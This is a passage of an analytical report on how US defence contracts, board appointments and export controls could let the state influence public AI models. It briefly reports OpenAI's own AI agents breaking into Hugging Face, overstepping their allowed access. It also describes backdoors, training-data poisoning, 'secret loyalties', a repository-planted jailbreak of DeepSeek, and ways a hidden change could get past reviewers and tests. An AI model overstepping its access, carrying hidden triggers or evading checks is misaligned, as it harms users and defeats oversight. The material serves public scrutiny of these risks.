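# National security ties of US AI developers and the risk of state influence over their models

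## What would count as state influence over an AI model?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta make most of the leading American AI models, which run products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between them, these companies hold defence contracts, employ former military and intelligence officials or seat them on their boards, and let government staff test new models before public release. They also supply the public in the US and much of the rest of the world. State influence over a model can therefore mean a special version for soldiers, a delay before release, a change of tone that an agency openly requests, or a hidden instruction in the public version. Public debate often fails to distinguish between these, although evidence of one is seldom evidence of another.

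The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, runs the armed forces. It spends far more on AI than any other federal agency, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and security weaknesses.

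### How a developer makes and releases a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A computer runs the user's text through them, layer after layer, to produce a response. Nobody writes the numbers by hand. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the developer starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them step by step against training data.

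Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in books, articles and much of the internet. After "four score and seven", for example, the likely word is "years". The resulting model holds an enormous amount of information but is a poor product. Post-training then uses far fewer examples, such as sample conversations or answers that people or other models have graded. This stage largely settles what the model will do, refuse and say. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while later adjustments are relatively cheap and can be made to a finished model without paying for the initial training again.

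The developer then adds safeguards. Some are refusals that the model learned in training, and others are separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. The operator also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. Companies often put policy there, and they can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model.

Release comes last. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it through a chat window or a programming interface. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026, when Rescorla wrote, all of the most capable models were closed, meaning that their developers kept the weights secret. American companies also release open-weight models. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that Meta published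 one, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

Someone could change the model at any of these stages. Training data come first because outsiders supply so much of them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats corrupted pre-training and post-training data as the main routes of attack. It cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion weights a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular cue. For post-training data, *Open Source AI Is Back* (Park and Shih, 2026), an investors' blog post, points to the crowdsourcing platforms where people label examples for Western developers with little vetting. It suggests that a hostile state could submit labels there, but adds that nobody has proved that one did.

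The provider of a hosted model can, in Rescorla's words, change it "at will" after release, and can make it behave differently for particular users. The provider can do this without changing the weights, by using software in front of the model to pick out certain questions and handle them separately. A downloaded model stays the same, and its owner can test it as often as they like and compare it with earlier copies. But the owner cannot work out what the weights are for by reading them. Open weights therefore protect only against changes made after the download, and the owner still has to trust whoever trained the model.

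Some alterations are easy to see. Rescorla mentions two that users noticed: Chinese models refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, effusively praising Musk for a period.

### Requested, compelled and covert changes

A requested change is one that the state asks for openly and the developer may decline, though declining usually means losing a sale. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met certain standards of political neutrality, in response to what he called "woke AI". The Brennan Center expected the Defense Department to have an outsize influence on how the order worked in practice because it buys so much. A developer can satisfy such a customer with a government version, which is a separate model or configuration, and leave the public product unchanged. It may also decide that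 keeping two versions is too much trouble and give everyone the government's. A purchasing rule for federal agencies would then change the model that the public uses, including people in other countries, without any secrecy or compulsion.

A change is compelled if it follows from a legal order or a threatened penalty. Compulsion can be hard to distinguish from a request, because a customer as large as the government can punish a refusal without issuing an order. Amazon alleged something similar in 2019, when it sued the first Trump administration over a $10 billion military cloud contract that had gone to Microsoft. It claimed that Trump, who disliked the newspaper owned by Amazon's founder, had exerted "improper pressure." The Pentagon replaced the contract with a new one that included Amazon, and the suit was dismissed without a court deciding whether the allegation was true.

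A covert change is one that the developer, or somebody inside it, makes for the state and conceals from users. Banerjee and Aarne define a system as having integrity when it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Under this definition, a model would lack integrity if a chief executive approved a hidden change as a favour to an intelligence agency, even though the change was authorised. Whether a change was compelled is a separate question from whether it was concealed, since a company could be forced to make a change and announce it the same day, or could make one willingly and tell nobody.

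Banerjee and Aarne also rank hidden changes by sophistication. A steady political slant is the crudest, and ordinary evaluations have a fair chance of finding it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it receives a specific cue. For example, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except one contractor. The most sophisticated is what they call a secret loyalty, where the model pursues a particular party's interests across many situations without needing a cue. They judged that models could not yet do this but might before long.

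Control over who may use a model, and when, is different from all of these. In the clearest example, on 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) recounts that the company had to disable both models worldwide. They stayed off for 18 days. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which criticises the decision, calls the export-control power behind it a "kill switch". The directive was a drastic use of state power, but it restricted who could have the models and did not require Anthropic to change how they answered.

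An executive order earlier that month introduced a milder form of the same control. Under its voluntary programme, the government can test models with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before their wider release, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The programme does not cover open-weight models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the threshold for including a model is classified, so outsiders cannot check where it is set.

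Government control over access to a model can still lead to changes in the model itself. According to RUSI, the June directive arose partly from a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A company whose product is off the market has a strong reason to change whatever the government objects to. Such a change would be compelled even if no official demanded it in writing.

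### Four conditions

The state can use its ties with a developer to alter the models other people use only if those ties give it access, leverage, concealment and reach.

Access means that the state can reach the training or release process, or people who can. An engineer who controls the post-training data, or the servers that run the finished model, can change the model's weights. Buying a service or testing a model with questions lets someone see its answers but not change its weights. Some well-meant proposals would bring officials closer to having access. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the intelligence agencies to stage mock attacks on developers' systems to find vulnerabilities before China does. This is a sensible defensive measure, but it would also show those agencies how to get into the systems.

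Leverage is whatever gets the firm to agree: money, a legal order, a threat, or an executive's belief that the request is right. An agency with its own agent on the training team could act without the firm's agreement, but it would need much deeper access and would have to deceive the company as well as the public.

Concealment means hiding the change from users, outside researchers and any employee who might object. This condition applies only to covert changes, since a state may also act openly. Nobody guarantees that the available tests will expose a backdoor. According to an article in War on the Rocks, no certificate can prove that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor.

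Reach means that the change enters the version that others use. If the Defense Department obtains a model with fewer refusals for a classified network, it has had access and leverage but not necessarily reach, because the public product may be unchanged. A change to a hosted model can reach anywhere from one user to all of them. A change to an open-weight model has to be in the file on the day of release, because nobody can alter the copies people have already downloaded. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* makes the same point about bans, which cannot recall weights once users have downloaded them.

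Later sections apply these conditions to each tie. A tie that supplies only one condition may still matter, because it can combine with another tie. For example, a contract might give the state leverage while a former official gives it access.

### The argument from symmetry with Chinese models

Much of the suspicion of American models is based on reasoning taken from Washington's case against Chinese ones. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen wrote that a company that adopts a model also takes in the influence of the developers who trained it, and that increasingly those developers "answer to Beijing". They compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion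 programme to remove. They also accused Beijing of giving models away to make other countries dependent on them.

Most of this still reads naturally with Washington in place of Beijing. American developers answer to American law. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in August 2026 that he wanted American open models to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", so the US government is also seeking worldwide use of its country's models.

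The writer Cory Doctorow argues on his site Pluralistic (2026) that the United States has "planted demolition charges" in the world's digital infrastructure, and that other countries need to move to open and verifiable alternatives. Ethan Zuckerman makes a similar argument about AI in a column summarised in UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*. He believes the government's quarrel with Anthropic, which it labelled a "supply chain risk", gives other nations a reason to build on Chinese open models instead of American ones. Both men's strongest evidence concerns the power to cut people off, and the shutdown of June 2026 supports them on that point but provides much less evidence about hidden changes.

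Governments already restrict one another's technology companies on the grounds that a foreign state could compel them, without having to show that it did. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) compares the American programme to remove Huawei equipment with a Chinese directive, "Document 79", which gives state-owned firms, including banks and energy companies, until 2027 to replace the foreign software in their systems. France's cybersecurity agency requires cloud suppliers to government and vital services to be immune from non-European law. Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, notes the similarity but does not support such policies, because he thinks the resulting barriers are costly and easy to get round.

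The counterargument is that a developer's ties to a state don't prove that the state can influence its models, or that it has done so. The best-known people to make this argument were defending Chinese models. Jason Corso, who teaches AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia, in the article that KrASIA republished, that a deliberate backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented instance. He said current models struggle to retain the necessary triggers reliably. Kyle Miller of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the important question is where a model runs, because a Chinese open-weight model on a company's own machines cannot send data to Beijing. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, makes a similar point in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, where she asks who "owns and operates" the server.

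Corso's doubt is in tension with the 250-document experiment. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case outside the laboratory. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for training, and this created a way around the safeguards of DeepSeek's model. That was the work of one outsider, so it is not evidence that a developer built a backdoor for its government. Miller and Sacks respond to a worry about spying, but a model on a private server can write insecure code for a chosen victim without leaking any data.

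The test of who runs the server also reflects worse on American companies than on Chinese ones, because the best American models are hosted. Pierre Baque, whose firm Neural Concept sells design software to manufacturers, told Nikkei Asia that many manufacturers in Europe and the United States use Chinese open weights because they do not trust OpenAI or Anthropic with critical data. In purely technical terms, a hosted American model is easier for its developer to change after release, and harder for outsiders to examine, than a Chinese model that users run on their own machines.

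So the case for treating the two countries differently has to rest on their institutions: what the law allows a government to demand, whether a company can refuse and go to court, and whether employees and the press can speak. The Washington Examiner article takes that side, describing trust as America's advantage in AI and warning that Washington may squander it. The advantage is plausible, but it depends on American courts and companies resisting pressure from an administration, and it helps foreign customers less than American ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of countries that depend on other people's models, recommends keeping lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, since Washington may regulate its allies' use of foreign open models as well as their access to American closed ones. A stored copy would have kept a model available to such a country through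 the 18 days in June, but its government would still have to trust that the copy was sound when it arrived.

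## What do the defence and intelligence contracts require?

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for fighting, intelligence, logistics and office work. Neither side published the terms, but some became public in September 2026, when an American news site obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the papers, much of which the government blacked out. Only OpenAI's papers include a later agreement for classified networks, so the collection is a better guide to the prototype work than to what the military now runs on those networks.

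### An exchange of information

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" clause that works in both directions. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on how those models perform and what the companies expect to build next, and comment on its plans for using AI. They send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to brief the military on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible use. In return, the companies may receive test datasets based on military tasks, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces.

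The stated purpose of those last briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies", one of the few phrases in the papers that could affect models the public uses. Suppose a company learned in a classified briefing that a hostile state was using chatbots to plan attacks on power grids. It might train its next public model to refuse such requests, or delay its release by a month. The change might well be a good one, and the company would have made it freely, since the clause creates no duty to act on a briefing. But the state would have prompted a change that users would see and the company could not explain to them.

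The contracts also say that the exchange should allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This usually means that the customer's staff try the model and record where it fails, the developer adjusts the system prompt, filters or weights, and the staff try it again. The wording leaves unclear whether the model is a copy made for the Pentagon or the general one that everybody uses. Developers often improve their general models in response to large customers' complaints, and a model that gets better at reading intelligence reports probably gets better at reading insurance files too. Such improvements would influence the public product, though in a fairly harmless way.

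Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that the papers show company engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. The clauses do show close collaboration, with company staff advising the military and building things for it, but they give no sign that officials work on the companies' own training teams.

The companies also promised "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of models they have not yet released so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. She says their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies. For other users, the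 main effect is that the military learns what is coming before the public does. This puts an agency in a better position to ask for a delay, but not to alter the model.

Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, the items a company hands over to the Pentagon, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Because deliverables go to the customer, the redacted descriptions more probably cover military products than changes to commercial ones, though outsiders cannot check this.

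### "Any lawful use"

The main dispute in the later negotiations was over who decides what the military may do with a model. In an AI strategy memorandum signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under this standard the military may use a model for any purpose the law allows, and the developer cannot add prohibitions of its own. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises this memorandum and two others on AI from the same day for defence contractors.

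What the standard permits depends on what the law forbids, which in this field is rather little. In a letter to Hegseth in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department also regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. A department directive does require weapon systems to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it, and Warren asked whether it intended to.

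OpenAI accepted the standard for classified work on 27 February 2026 and published some of the wording the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. One published clause rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Another rules out domestic law enforcement except where permitted by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police.

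The Intercept concluded that the deal still allows any use the government considers legal. That seems right about the published clauses, which mostly restate existing law. The word "unconstrained" could also allow monitoring under some constraint, and the privacy clause covers only US persons, so it does not protect foreign users. Anthropic refused to sign without firmer prohibitions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

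A contract can allow an officer to ask for a ranked list of targets, but a model trained for the general public may still decline to write one. Reed Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that, for an earlier and less sensitive deployment, OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful uses" but kept its standard guardrails, which could block some requests. The "all lawful uses" standard therefore creates demand for models that refuse less.

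### Engineers with the military

The 27 February amendment requires OpenAI to embed engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region of the world. OpenAI also says that these engineers will hold security clearances and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

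The engineers go from the company to the military, so this is a weaker form of access than it may sound. An engineer at a headquarters can adjust what that headquarters uses. To affect anyone else, they would need authority to change OpenAI's commercial models or the servers that run them, and the legible parts of the amendment don't grant that authority.

The clearances matter more. People who hold them may not discuss classified matters with colleagues who lack them, including most of their managers. If an official asked a cleared engineer for something improper, the engineer might have few people at the company to consult. But cleared safety researchers could see how the military uses the model and object to it, which staff without clearances could not do. OpenAI therefore presents these researchers as a protection. Whether they work as one depends on whom they can complain to, which the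 company has not explained.

The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The section might let OpenAI monitor the military's use of its system, let the military inspect the system, or both. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which might contain one.

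### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A clause that both parties say they never agreed to is the best evidence of what the Pentagon has wanted from a developer. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* found it in an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003. Under a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", this version listed work on national security problems among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined mission models as ones that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", but did not specify which requests the military had in mind or how low a rate would count as minimal.

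The site had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government also signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which records that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. When the site asked whether the version with the clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed contract.

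Hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's research chief, then suggested the document might be a draft, but admitted he was unsure what it was or why officials had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the correct one would follow, but could not say when.

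OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the department proposed the wording in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither side has released the signed text. The amendment of 27 February contains the same heading about mission models, but everything beneath it is blacked out.

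The lawyer's reversal could have corrected an honest mistake, since a freedom-of-information office can release the wrong file. The signatures of 6 February are harder to explain, although they do not prove which text the signatories saw. Until somebody produces the signed contract, outsiders have only OpenAI's account and a conflicting document that the government first confirmed and then disowned.

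The disputed clause covered models "designed for national security use cases" and not the ChatGPT that the public uses, so the dispute matters less for other users than the headlines suggested. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that would rarely refuse. If OpenAI turned the request down and kept the contract, then in February 2026 a developer could refuse the military on this point without losing the work. If OpenAI agreed to the request, it misled the public about a government version.

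Khlaaf thinks that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean that a developer removes only the refusals that obstruct military work and keeps others, such as those about biological weapons. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined The Intercept's request for help prioritising targets for drone strikes, and a military planner would find such a model useless for that job. In its published account of its February agreement, OpenAI says that it is not giving the department models with their guardrails off.

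### Government versions

Anthropic has advertised something close to what OpenAI denies. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announces a custom set of models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Ordinary models tend to refuse to work with documents marked secret, which makes them little use to analysts who have to read them. The Claude Gov models are also better at understanding intelligence documents, interpreting cybersecurity data and reading languages that matter to the agencies. Anthropic built them using feedback from its government customers and limits access to people who work in classified environments. It says they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

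A developer can make a version like this by giving a copy of the finished model more post-training on examples that give useful answers instead of refusals, or by loosening the copy's filters and system prompt. Neither method changes the model the public uses.

The other companies supply versions of their models through GenAI.mil, a portal for the department's three million military and civilian staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. Google and xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard and, according to Albergotti, "even removed some model-level restrictions". But he reported in February that OpenAI was offering the same ChatGPT that anyone could use. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had called it a "custom version", and Breaking Defense (2026) described all the models on the portal as modified forms of the public ones. These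 accounts are consistent if OpenAI customised the servers, data handling and interface but not the weights.

If the military and the public use the same model weights, any change OpenAI makes to those weights to satisfy the Pentagon reaches every user. A separate military model gives the Pentagon less reason to care how the public's model behaves, even though a separate model with few refusals sounds more alarming than a shared one with ordinary safeguards.

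So far, the commercial products have come first and the military versions have followed. Work on a version of ChatGPT that could handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below secret) began in February, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI expected it to be ready in early July, but ChatGPT Mil arrived on 31 August, the same day as an approved version of Grok, according to Brandi Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). At a conference the next month, an official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official also complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, offered no way to build agents or connect the models to an inbox. The delay and missing features suggest that the Pentagon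 is not steering the product.

Hegseth's January memorandum could change this. It calls for the military to receive the newest models within 30 days of public release. A developer with a month to prepare a military version has a reason to build the military's requirements into the general model from the start. The memorandum also directs the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to develop objectivity tests for use in purchasing. If a company preferred not to maintain two models, such a test could affect its public product in the same way as President Trump's earlier order on political neutrality.

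OpenAI states that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and that it does not use the data to train its public models. If it keeps this promise, soldiers' conversations cannot shape those models. The promise does not cover what OpenAI's staff learn from working with the military, and no contract could prevent them from retaining that knowledge.

No clause that The Intercept has been able to read requires a developer to change a public model or to hide a change from users. The government could still influence a public model indirectly, through a classified briefing that affects a release, feedback that ends up in the general model, or a purchasing rule that a developer also applies to its public model because maintaining separate versions would cost more. The redacted pages might contain something more direct, but a contract would be a strange place to record a secret arrangement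 because contract managers, lawyers and eventually courts read contracts.

### Who holds the weights?

A government that holds a model's weights can do far more with the model than one that sends questions to a company's server. When the first contracts were new, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's former AI centre, spoke to DefenseScoop about how little the department was disclosing and asked, among other things, whether the companies had handed over their raw weights. The answer seems to vary by arrangement.

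OpenAI says that its classified service for the Pentagon runs only in the cloud and that the company keeps control of its "safety stack", the trained refusals and filters around the model. By that account, OpenAI decides how the model behaves when the military uses it. The agreement also excludes the NSA and similar agencies unless they negotiate a new agreement. Anthropic's Claude models reached classified networks through the defence software firm Palantir, which built them into its own products.

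OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, goes further. It is separate from the Pentagon's contracts because the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, which puts a copy of the model's weights on a government machine. Depending on the terms and the security around the copy, people at the laboratory could in principle retrain it or remove its refusals. They could also search it for inputs that get past its safeguards, and such inputs would often work on a public model with the same or similar weights. But they could not use the copy to change what OpenAI's other customers receive, because those answers come from OpenAI's own servers.

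The NSA has used Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, even though it is part of the department that labelled Anthropic a risk. The government was evidently willing to keep using a supplier it was punishing when the product was good enough. The NSA may have used the model to find weaknesses in other people's software or in its own, but neither use gives it access to Anthropic's training process.

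### The May 2026 agreements and the open-weight developers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the standard as "lawful operational use" and says little else about the terms. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the contracts covered. Several of the companies mainly rent out computing power, and their role may be to run other developers' models.

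Congress had learned no more than the public by July, according to Warren. She asked Hegseth for the full texts, whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, and whether the department had offered any of them narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. Warren is a Democratic critic of the administration, but others' findings support her complaint about secrecy. Most of the Pentagon's AI contracts are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal purchasing rules. The journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that they therefore do not appear on the government's main spending website. In George Washington University's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the result "regulation by contract". The department and its suppliers negotiate the terms that govern military AI, and few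 other people see them.

Two of the eight companies raise a different problem because they make, or plan to make, open-weight models. Nvidia, best known for its chips, also publishes language models. The military can download and retrain one without asking Nvidia, so it has little need to influence the version that everyone else downloads. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released any model when it won its contract, and Warren asked why the department had chosen it. If Reflection builds something into its first model to please the Pentagon, every downloaded copy will contain it. Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon asked Reflection to do this.

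In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its terms of use, which had banned military applications, and opened its open-weight Llama models to US national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The data company Scale AI immediately announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 with additional training for military work. Scale AI could make this version without Meta changing the public file, so other people who had downloaded Llama were unaffected.

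Meta has since moved closer to the armed forces, announcing in May 2025 that it would work with Anduril, a weapons company, to develop headsets for soldiers. That work gives Meta an interest in the Pentagon's goodwill, but the product is a device rather than a language model. Meta was not among the four companies with prototype contracts in 2025 and does not appear on the May 2026 list. Any contractor with the right approvals can still install a copy of Meta's models on classified networks, but the Pentagon has no known contract for that work through which to ask Meta for changes.

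### How much is the money worth?

The prototype contracts are small beside the companies' other income. A ceiling of $200 million over two years comes to at most $100 million a year. In early 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and OpenAI put its own at more than $20 billion. The yearly ceiling would have been about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue and no more than 0.5% of OpenAI's. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of over $400 billion for 2025, or roughly $100 million every two hours.

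The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend, and the Pentagon initially committed far less. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists $1,999,998 committed to OpenAI when its contract began, or 1% of the ceiling. Poulson reports another OpenAI contract, with the military's Cyber Command, worth $3.5 million. Sums like these give a company little reason to risk its reputation with hundreds of millions of customers by tampering with the product they use.

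The companies may care more about future contracts than current ones. The Pentagon's annual budget is close to a trillion dollars, and a supplier whose model is already on classified networks is well placed to win larger contracts. Competition among the companies gives the department more bargaining power. Some OpenAI employees supported the GenAI.mil deployment because they did not want to give Grok an advantage, according to a person who spoke to Albergotti. Warren's letter cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its objections.

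The department has also shown that it can replace a supplier within months, which makes a threat to leave credible. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That included all the work on Maven, a Palantir system used in military operations, where staff now had ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better", but the ongoing lawsuit gave him a strong reason to say so.

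Anthropic gave up the classified contract rather than accept terms without its two prohibitions, which suggests that the contract's value alone was not enough to make a developer give way on something it cared about. The government's stronger financial threat was to bar the company from all federal business.

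## What influence do former and serving officers inside the companies have?

Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board has drawn the most suspicion. A career Army officer, he ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in computer networks, from 2018 until he retired in February 2024. That June he joined the board and the company's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews models before release. Inside Philanthropy still listed him on both in August 2026. He also founded an institute for national defence at Vanderbilt University.

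OpenAI (2024) said it made the appointment for cybersecurity reasons, because it had to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data against increasingly sophisticated attacks. Another NSA veteran, Rob Joyce, was already advising the company on security. He had retired that spring as the agency's head of cybersecurity.

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked the NSA's surveillance files in 2013, rejected this explanation the next day. Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*, quotes him telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products, because there was "only one reason" to appoint an NSA director. He did not name the reason, but given his history he probably meant surveillance, and ChatGPT conversations would interest any intelligence agency. He had some grounds for distrust. In a letter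 that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought commercial data about Americans' internet use, which it did without warrants. But an agency can read conversations without changing the model, and Snowden offered no evidence that any agency was doing either at OpenAI.

### What the committee can do

When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the chair. The other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's chief lawyer. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers would brief the four on safety evaluations for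 major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until managers had dealt with their concerns.

The committee's formal powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that now controls a business called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the plan, obtained concessions in return for not doing so. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The committee can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power in almost the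 same words.

Kolter at first declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed a model, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, quotes this testimony and adds that Kolter recalled no resistance from the company. He did not explain which models the committee delayed or what it wanted changed.

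So Nakasone has a real say over when OpenAI releases a model. He also has some say over how it behaves, because mitigations often change the model or its filters, for example by training the model further to refuse a class of dangerous requests.

### Could a director have a model altered unseen?

A director mostly sees what managers choose to report, but Delaware law also lets directors inspect a company's records for purposes reasonably related to their position. Nakasone could therefore ask how OpenAI guards its weights, who has permission to change a model, and which tests a new model must pass. Passing the answers to the NSA would breach his duty of loyalty as a director, but would help the agency break into OpenAI's systems if it wanted to.

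Nakasone can order almost nothing on his own, because boards and committees act by voting and OpenAI's engineers answer to their managers, not to individual directors. To obtain a hidden change, he would have to recruit at least one engineer with permission to alter the training data, the system prompt or the servers. That engineer would need an excuse that satisfied the colleagues who review the work and a way to get the change past the pre-release tests. They might have to repeat this a few months later, when a new model replaced the old one.

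A former NSA director at a company could make it easier for an agency to recruit engineers there. An engineer who received an odd request from the agency might believe it was legitimate if the director vouched for it. But a general whose arrival made international news is poorly suited to secret work, and the agency could approach a little-known engineer without his help.

He could more plausibly misuse the committee's proper powers. If the NSA were exploiting flaws in a popular brand of router and did not want ChatGPT to help people find them, Nakasone could argue that such help was too dangerous and persuade the committee to require refusals. The engineers would carry out the decision in good faith, and users would notice the refusals but have no reason to doubt the safety explanation. This would take only one persuasive director and some trusting colleagues. It would be much less useful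 to an agency than a backdoor, however, because a committee that requires safeguards can make a model do less but can hardly tell engineers to make it write faulty code for a chosen victim.

Nakasone's colleagues on the committee are a weaker check than their formal powers suggest. Not For Private Gain notes that they are part-time and says it has found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the business. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. If managers can miss a break-in for a week, directors who depend on their briefings would probably miss a small, deliberate change to a model. However, Nakasone would also have trouble seeing what engineers were doing, so he could not easily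 direct such a change.

### What a retired general owes the state

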